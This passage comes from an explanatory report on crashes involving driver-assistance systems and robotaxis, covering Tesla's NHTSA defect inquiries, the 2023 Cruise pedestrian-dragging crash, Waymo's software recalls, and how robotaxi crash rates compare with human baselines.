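The replay also doesn't measure how much more often the new software brakes needlessly, which is what Uber had introduced the delay to avoid. Uber told investigators that false emergency stops hadn't increased since it removed the delay. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so its experience there can't show how often the new software would have braked needlessly at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe.

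## Tesla crashes and defect investigations

Tesla relies on customers who use its driver-assistance systems to watch the road, a job Uber paid a supervisor to do in its test car. Tesla sells two such systems, and it isn't always clear from crash reports which one was in use. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns and drives through junctions. Tesla rebuilt FSD as an end-to-end driving network with version 12, which began to reach customers in early 2024. Many of the best-known crashes happened before that release.

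### Two lorries and a barrier

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned across the path of a Model S that was driving on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer without braking, and its driver died. Tesla blamed the bright sky behind the white trailer. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path. The car might therefore have failed to brake for a darker trailer too.

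The NTSB also blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car's driver for relying on Autopilot instead of watching the road. It criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

A Model 3 on Autopilot drove under another crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, and its driver died too. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB again blamed a lorry driver who failed to give way and a car driver who relied too much on the automation. The Williston car used vision software from the supplier Mobileye. Tesla had since replaced it with its own, but the system still had the same weakness with crossing trailers.

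In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit. With no car ahead of it any more, it sped up from 62 to 71 mph (100 to 114 km/h) towards its set speed. It gave no collision warning and didn't brake before it hit the barrier at the end of the wedge, killing the driver. The NTSB attributed the steering error to the system's limitations and found that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

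All three cars ran Autopilot software from well before version 12. Their crashes show which objects an older system failed to respond to, but they aren't evidence about end-to-end networks.

### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas kept hitting stopped emergency vehicles. It started with 11 crashes, according to Digital Trends (2026). By the time it closed the inquiry, it had analysed 956, all reported by 30 August 2023 and so also from before version 12. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of these because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fall into three groups:

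- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

The frontal crashes are the most likely to involve perception errors. In a typical case, according to NHTSA, the driver isn't paying attention and the car meets something that Autopilot can't detect or respond to. But this grouping depends on what the driver could have done. If one car never detected a parked fire engine and another detected it but didn't brake, both crashes fall in this group, although only the first involved a perception error.

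NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged too much confidence and did too little to keep drivers attentive. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their warnings and controls, which addressed drivers' attention rather than what the cars could detect. Digital Trends reports that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. Crashes continued in cars that had received the update, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry to determine whether the remedy was adequate.

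### Fog, glare and an empty-looking road

NHTSA's main inquiry into FSD concerns a different fault, a car's failure to notice that its cameras can no longer see properly. Fog shows how this can happen. It reduces an object's contrast with its background roughly as

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β is larger in thicker fog. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car 60 metres away keeps about a sixth of its contrast, and one 90 metres away keeps about 7%. Suppose a network needs a sixth to detect a car. It can then detect one at 60 metres but none farther off, and the road beyond that point looks empty whether or not anything is there.

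With the half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier, a car that can see 60 metres ahead can safely drive at up to 24 m/s (86 km/h). If it is travelling at 30 m/s when a stopped car appears 60 metres ahead, it will hit that car at 19 m/s (68 km/h). The network may have detected the stopped car at the first possible moment and labelled it correctly, but it was driving too fast for the distance it could see.

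Failing to detect poor visibility is a separate fault from misreading an object. The printed wall in Mark Rober's test gave the camera a sharp but misleading picture. In fog or glare, the picture lacks information the network needs to read the road correctly, and training it to recognise more kinds of object can't restore that information. Engineers have to train the network to judge the quality of the picture, or add a separate check that does so.

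Tesla has a separate check, the degradation detection system, which it introduced when it began to remove radar from its cars in 2021. The system is meant to recognise when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise fog or dust after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off.

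If a driver takes two seconds to look up and brake, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 metres before it starts to slow, and another 75 while braking. An alert therefore comes too late to prevent a crash if it sounds less than 4.5 seconds before the car, at that speed, would reach a stopped vehicle.

Drivers can see fog without an alert, and Tesla requires them to watch the road at all times. This is a good argument for the driver's responsibility but a weaker defense of the system's design, because glare can overwhelm a camera without dazzling a person in sunglasses. A driver who sees the road clearly has no obvious reason to suspect that the camera is impaired.

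### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in the worst crash, a 2021 Model Y with FSD on killed a pedestrian, and that the other three involved Model 3s. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step that Just Auto says the agency must take before it can pursue a recall.

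NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. The first figure counts cars equipped with FSD, not cars that have malfunctioned.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The defect that NHTSA alleges is the failure to notice the poor visibility and warn the driver, so it can establish the defect without proving that a better network would have detected the vehicle.

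The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

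In April 2025, Tesla announced what it called a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claimed that this eliminates the degradation glare causes. If glare spoils a picture mainly when software processes it, working from the raw light readings could recover some of the detail. The approach seems less likely to help in thick fog, where much of the light from an object never reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

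The nine crashes provide little evidence about Tesla's current network. The fatal one happened before version 12 reached customers, so an older version of FSD was almost certainly driving. The inquiry covers every version, from the early "Beta" releases to FSD (Supervised), and the public summaries don't specify which was running in each of the other crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for this information in July 2026.

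Nine crashes also aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA is examining six more incidents and believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period because of limits in how the company stored and labelled its data. NHTSA has also asked for the distance Tesla's cars drive each month on FSD, on Autopilot and under manual control. Calculating a crash rate for fog would also require the number of those miles driven in fog.

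### "Radar Saves Us"

In part four of its 24-part July request, NHTSA asks Tesla for the test records behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" and for all internal messages about it. Tesla had handed over the document earlier in the inquiry. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

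Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the document's title that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but Electrek had not seen the document, and one can't tell from the title what Tesla tested, how radar performed or who in the company agreed with the conclusions.

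Elon Musk has said that ordinary radar made perception worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his post: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of useful information relative to the errors mixed in with it. Musk also told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras. Whether radar would have prevented these crashes depends on how the software used it, which is a question for the trials of safeguards.

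NHTSA's request also covers the warnings. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked for any studies behind the change. A silent yellow message is easier to miss, especially for a driver already looking away from the road. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, since drivers can learn to ignore a loud alarm that sounds too often.

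NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each suggests that the system is more capable than it is. Tesla posted that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions". When a driver asked about texting while using FSD, Musk replied in a post, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Such statements may affect whether drivers are watching the road when the network fails.

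Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those answers to 23 September. They include the material on "Radar Saves Us" and the software version in each crash. Digital Trends' timeline of the inquiries, which runs to mid-October, lists no recall or closure. Tesla can ask NHTSA to treat its answers as confidential, so the public may not see them even if the agency relies on them.

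### Red lights and wrong lanes

Poor visibility can't explain every error. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2.88 million cars after reports that FSD had run red lights and changed into lanes against the direction of traffic. The inquiry opened with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD hadn't recognised a signal correctly, and others that it hadn't stopped completely. Tesla did not comment when the inquiry opened, but it updated its software that week.

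Tesla had been supplying end-to-end software for well over a year by then, so this inquiry is probably better evidence about such networks than the older crashes are. But Xinhua's figures don't separate software versions, and some of the reports may concern earlier ones.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) covers whether FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately. A car may enter a junction on red because it took the light for green, because it followed the signal for another lane, or because it detected the correct red light and drove on anyway. Only the first two are perception errors. Even if the driver's screen shows a red light, that doesn't prove the system used it to plan the car's path.

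Most of the 58 reports didn't involve a crash, but the errors are still unacceptable, because running a red light is unsafe even when nobody is crossing.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 80 violations on file. Electrek (2026) reports that 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and four from the media. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the cars got worse, since news of an inquiry encourages people to complain. Tesla told NHTSA in January that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day, or about four weeks' work. It called the combined demands of several inquiries "unduly burdensome". Reuters (2026) reports that NHTSA extended the deadline for key answers to 23 February. The agency granted further extensions on 20 February, 4 March and 20 March. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2026) records the last of these.

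### Braking for nothing

Another NHTSA inquiry, opened in February 2022 and closed in July 2026, concerned the opposite error, sudden braking for no apparent reason. Hundreds of owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars had complained that this happened while driver assistance was on. Those early complaints involved software older than version 12.

Such complaints are consistent with the software detecting an object that wasn't there, but they are weak evidence of it, because a driver notices only the braking and an empty road. The software might instead have placed a real lorry from the next lane in the car's own lane, or applied the wrong speed limit. Only the car's logs could show which of these happened.

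Needless braking is also relevant to the crashes in fog. In its July request, NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected the number of real hazards the system missed. Uber delayed its car's braking because of the same trade-off. If Tesla made FSD less likely to brake for fog or glare, that change may also have made the system less likely to brake for a car obscured by them. No public evidence shows that this happened. NHTSA has asked for the counts of both kinds of error, before and after each change, that it would need to check.

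### The patrol car in Fairfield

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. It passed cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends.

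Investigators had not confirmed the driver's account when Digital Trends described the crash, and the police had not released the car's model or software version. The driver could have been mistaken about which system was on, or switched it off without realising. The car's data logs could show which system, if any, was on. Until someone publishes them, the crash can't count as a failure of FSD, even though it resembles the collisions with emergency vehicles that prompted the first Autopilot inquiry.

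If the driver's account is correct, the network drove into a closed road while he was asleep, and the system that monitors the driver's face and eyes by camera didn't get him to respond. Tesla's manual says that the monitoring doesn't work when the light is poor or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that in the version released in November, the monitoring works more often with hats and sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles.

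NHTSA had raised concerns about tired drivers a year before the crash. In a message to Tesla, Topka (2025), who heads the agency's defect investigations, questioned a feature that seemed to promote FSD to drivers the car had classified as drowsy. She worried that people would rely too much on a system that needs an alert supervisor. A drowsy driver is less likely to notice when FSD makes a mistake, though they may well steer worse than FSD does, which is presumably the argument for the feature.

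### What the public crash reports leave out

Most public information about recent crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or driverless operation. Two US senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of these crashes as confidential business information.

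In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla had crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the company had redacted the details. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported similar filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Neither headline specifies which system was driving, so these deaths can't be attributed to the end-to-end network or to the older Autopilot software. Tesla also withheld the description of events in all four reports of crashes involving supervised Cybercab test cars, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). One of those cars was travelling at 85 km/h.

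Without a description, an outsider can't tell whether the car missed an object, misjudged its speed or detected it correctly and failed to brake, or whether the driver caused the crash by taking over. NHTSA doesn't have this problem because it receives the unredacted material. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to withhold parts of its data on 22 incidents from the public. Such data can contain legitimate trade secrets, but a plain account of what the car hit doesn't seem to be one.

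Tesla defends FSD mainly with crash statistics. Its finance chief reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In their letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, the senators dispute how Tesla reached such figures. Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a national count of crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, which is a broader category. If airbags went off in only half of the crashes that led to a tow, Tesla's cars would appear twice as safe as average even if they crashed just as often. The national figures also include many older cars without modern safety features.

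Another objection is that Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, and its visibility inquiry uses 15. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact but still crashes, Tesla's statistics would leave out the crash, while NHTSA's rule would cover it. But the longer window also includes crashes that a driver alone caused, well after switching FSD off.

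Some severe crashes may be missing from the federal reports, because a collision can destroy the equipment that sends the car's data to Tesla. Since the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, the reports also can't confirm or refute Tesla's safety claims. A rise in reported crashes could mean that FSD had become more dangerous, or only that more people were using it.

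## Crashes, recalls and crash rates of driverless taxis

The crash of a driverless taxi cannot be blamed on an inattentive supervisor, and the taxi's operator has to report any defect. When a company recalls driving software, it files a report with NHTSA that describes the fault, the events that exposed it and the remedy, which is usually an update the company has already installed. These reports are useful, but the company writes them itself and often describes the fault in a single sentence.

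### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one legal and one technical. He warns readers to assume that both reports, one of them heavily redacted, present Cruise as favourably as possible.

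The Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane had just set off from a traffic light when the woman began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. The Cruise car was already tracking her. While she crossed its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph (9 to 22 km/h), because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. She cleared its lane, but oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane.

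The software predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car stopped tracking her reliably.

The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane when the car was 6.6 metres away and travelling at 18.4 mph (30 km/h). The technical report concluded that braking then would have avoided her. By the formula used earlier, the car needed to slow at 5.2 m/s² to stop in time if the brakes acted at once, or 6.9 m/s² if they acted a fifth of a second later. But it sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

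The car's response to the collision led to the recall. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car, which had been stationary for only a twentieth of a second, dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because it had detected her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the consultancy Exponent also found in its technical report that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about its own position.

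As in Tempe, the system had useful evidence about a pedestrian and stopped using it. According to Koopman's timeline, the woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. It had also tracked a person right beside the car until seconds before the impact. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* that the car had no camera underneath and that nobody had ever thought of such a case, but the timeline makes this a weaker excuse.

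Cruise had a reason to make its cars pull over, as stranded robotaxis had blocked streets in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that criticism of these blockages influenced the design. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's taxis later also froze and blocked other cars, during a power failure in the city in December 2025. But a car that has hit something that might be a person can wait a few seconds before pulling over. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

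Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed the collision detection so that a car would stay where it was after such an impact. The change addresses the dragging but doesn't make the car brake earlier when someone has just been hit in the next lane.

### A pickup, a pole and a chain

Waymo filed four recalls between February 2024 and December 2025, and at least two more in 2026. The table draws on its filings.

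| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars met | What went wrong | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | 444 | A pickup on tow at an angle | Wrong prediction of its motion | Two low-speed contacts, no injuries | New software |
| June 2024 | 672 | A utility pole in an alley | Low "damage score"; no hard road edge on the map | One damaged car | New software and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Chains and gates | Faulty detection or faulty response | 16 collisions, no injuries | New software |
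| Dec 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | Cars moved off to avoid blocking the bus | 12 citations, no collisions | Waiting for the bus now takes priority |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A flooded road | Car slowed but didn't stop | An empty car entered the water | Cars avoid such roads when flooding is likely |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Motorway roadworks | Zone not recognised, or other hazards given priority | 13 cars entered; no collisions listed | Better recognition, lower speed |

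The pickup was being towed backwards in Phoenix, at an angle that left it partly in the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collision to a wrong prediction of the pickup's future motion. The report doesn't specify the prediction, but the pickup kept moving in a different direction from the one its wheels suggested, which vehicles rarely do. Cruise's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes a similar problem, in which software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles.

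Several minutes after the first collision, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Two human drivers might also make the same mistake, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so the others are likely to repeat one car's error until the company changes that software.

A driverless taxi can detect an object and still hit it. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley to collect a passenger drove into a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h), a speed given in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The alley's poles stood at street level instead of behind a kerb. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen if the perception system gave a pole a low damage score, the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road, the pole stood in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made the car keep clear.

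Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but a car needs some way to rank the objects it detects. As Popular Science notes, a car that stopped or swerved for every small branch wouldn't get far. In the braking rule given earlier, C(hit) is the harm of hitting an object. The car can be almost certain that the pole is there, but if it sets C(hit) near zero, the rule won't make it brake. A benchmark that checks boxes and positions could still count the pole as correctly detected.

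Waymo changed both the software and the map. Either change might have prevented this crash, so the remedy's success doesn't show how well the new software judges a pole that is missing from the map. The filing also doesn't explain how a low score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests, a question raised in the blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers collisions with gates and chains, is even less specific. It attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Thin chains would be hard to detect. With the camera used in earlier examples, whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a chain 2 centimetres thick is only one pixel wide in the image at 20 metres. A gate is much larger, so size alone can't explain all 16 collisions. They took place over two years,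 and Waymo had been working on the problem before NHTSA opened its inquiry in May 2024.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in October. Waymo said that its car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

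Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a different cause for the wider pattern. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

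Testing whether the cars could detect a school bus would have missed this fault, because they were already stopping for it. The rule about priority vehicles had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed the predictions it depended on. So a better prediction method can make a car more dangerous if nobody retests the rules that use its output.

Waymo installed the software update between 5 and 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from Austin's school district, which complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the new software. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta nine, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless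 Cars Enter More Cities*. At least four of Austin's violations came after the update was complete, so a delay in installing it can't explain them.

In one case, a remote assistant made the mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings on the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for a bus and prompted the assistant, who was in Michigan, to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Referring the question to a person was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it made the car's behaviour depend on someone viewing the scene from another state.

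On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. Anews (2026) reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which date Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true if later updates fixed what the recall hadn't. But citations count only recorded violations, such as those that cameras on the buses captured in Austin.

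Waymo also says it does better than human drivers around school buses. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said people in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's two dozen violations in about half a school year would be roughly 50 a year, or 0.5% of 10,000. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin. The quoted statement doesn't include that share.

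### Floods, roadworks and a child

The two recalls of 2026 concern faster roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Slowing was a good first response, but the car also needed a rule for stopping if it still couldn't determine whether it could cross. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still working on a final remedy and was using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely.

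In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway roadworks in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put measures in place. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to the cars failing to recognise the roadworks, giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Several networks also failed at altered construction sites in the Fail2Drive simulations, but Waymo's cars have more sensors and learned from real roads, so the causes may differ.

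Waymo's new software recognises roadworks better and slows the car when it may be inside them. Slowing the car is useful even if recognition remains imperfect, because the software does it without first confirming that the car is in roadworks.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h). It cited a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

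If those figures are right, the car reacted very well. But the model takes the speed of 17 mph as given, while NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. The braking formula shows how much a small difference in speed could have mattered. A car that brakes from 17 to 6 mph over a certain distance could, with the same braking, have stopped in that distance from

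√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

A car travelling about 1 mph slower might therefore have stopped just short of her. This rough calculation uses Waymo's own speed figures and assumes the girl would have moved the same way. Even perfect perception could not have changed the speed the car had already chosen when she came into view.

### Tesla's robotaxis and Avride

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between the service's launch in June 2025 and January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). The cars use FSD, and they carried a safety monitor for nearly all of their driving in that period. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxis Reportedly Involved In 14 Crash Incidents Since Launch* (2026) lists the five most recent crashes. One car hit a fixed object at 17 mph (27 km/h), two reversed into objects at 1 or 2 mph, one collided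 with a lorry at 4 mph, and one collided with a bus while stationary.

Tesla at first redacted its descriptions of these crashes but later made them public. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. One operator drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence, and another hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph (14 km/h). Without the description, the second crash would look like a network's failure to recognise an unusual object. In other cases, Tesla's cars clipped the mirrors of other vehicles, and one hit a dog that had run into the street.

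The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a report from Dallas in September 2026, in which a robotaxi carrying two passengers drove over a pothole at 29 mph (47 km/h) near a work zone. One passenger reported seeking medical care. The summary doesn't indicate whether the car detected the pothole.

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, another robotaxi developer, after its cars had 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. All happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one caused a minor injury. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA said this may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient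 competence". Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily declined. In August, it recalled 223 vehicles to correct unsafe lane changes, merging and veering.

A car that hits an object partly blocking its lane may have missed the object, misjudged its width or planned a path through too narrow a gap. The last explanation is plausible because the driving networks that Bulat and colleagues tested in simulation drove into gaps that were too small, but the published summaries can't confirm it.

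### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo has a much better case on average crash rates. It claims 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also claims 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Waymo had driven more than 127 million miles without a human driver when journalists cited the first two figures in early 2026, and has since put its total above 200 million. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

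With this much driving, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference in injury crashes, which are fairly common. Chance matters more for rare events. Suppose human drivers would have had 25 serious crashes over a certain distance and the taxis had two. That is 92% fewer, but a 95% interval for the taxis' expected count runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. The taxis would clearly be safer, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 71% to 99%.

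Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.25 per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would average 2.5 deaths over 200 million miles, and would have about an 8% chance of having none. The absence of deaths over that distance would therefore be only moderate evidence that a fleet has a lower death rate than the average driver.

These calculations assume that crashes are independent, but robotaxi errors often aren't. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup, and the 13 cars that entered roadworks did so on only three dates. If shared faults cause serious crashes to cluster, the uncertainty is greater than the usual formula gives.

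### Which human driver?

The choice of human baseline can affect a comparison of crash rates as much as the number of crashes does. Waymo's taxis operate only in certain cities, and the company has at times kept them off motorways and flood-prone roads, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. It must also count the same kinds of crashes, because operators report 1 mph contacts that most people would never report to the police.

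How the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis compares with that of human drivers depends on which human crashes are counted. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) reproduces Electrek's estimate that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash every 57,000 miles. That is four times Tesla's own figure for minor collisions by human drivers, one every 229,000 miles, and nearly nine times the rate of police-reported crashes, one every 500,000 miles.

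Neither ratio is reliable. Tesla's 14 crashes include the collision between the bus and the stationary car and the two crashes involving remote operators, and the mileage is an extrapolation. With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. But the safety monitors probably prevented some crashes, which makes the software look better than it was. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that robotaxi crashes have since grown faster than the miles driven. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, and the trend could also reflect a move into more difficult traffic.

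Waymo compares its cars with two human baselines. Its crash statistics use a population that includes drunk and distracted drivers, while its account of the Santa Monica crash uses a fully attentive driver. Both are reasonable, because the population baseline helps a city estimate whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, and the attentive driver helps to judge how well a car handled a particular emergency. Koopman objects when a company changes the standard to suit each part of a crash. He accuses the Exponent report of comparing the Cruise car with a superhuman robot at one point, an immature robot at another, and an ordinary human driver at a third.

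Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, but still decided to recall its software. This suggests that even a favourable average doesn't excuse a fault the company can fix.

### How a safe fleet can have strange crashes

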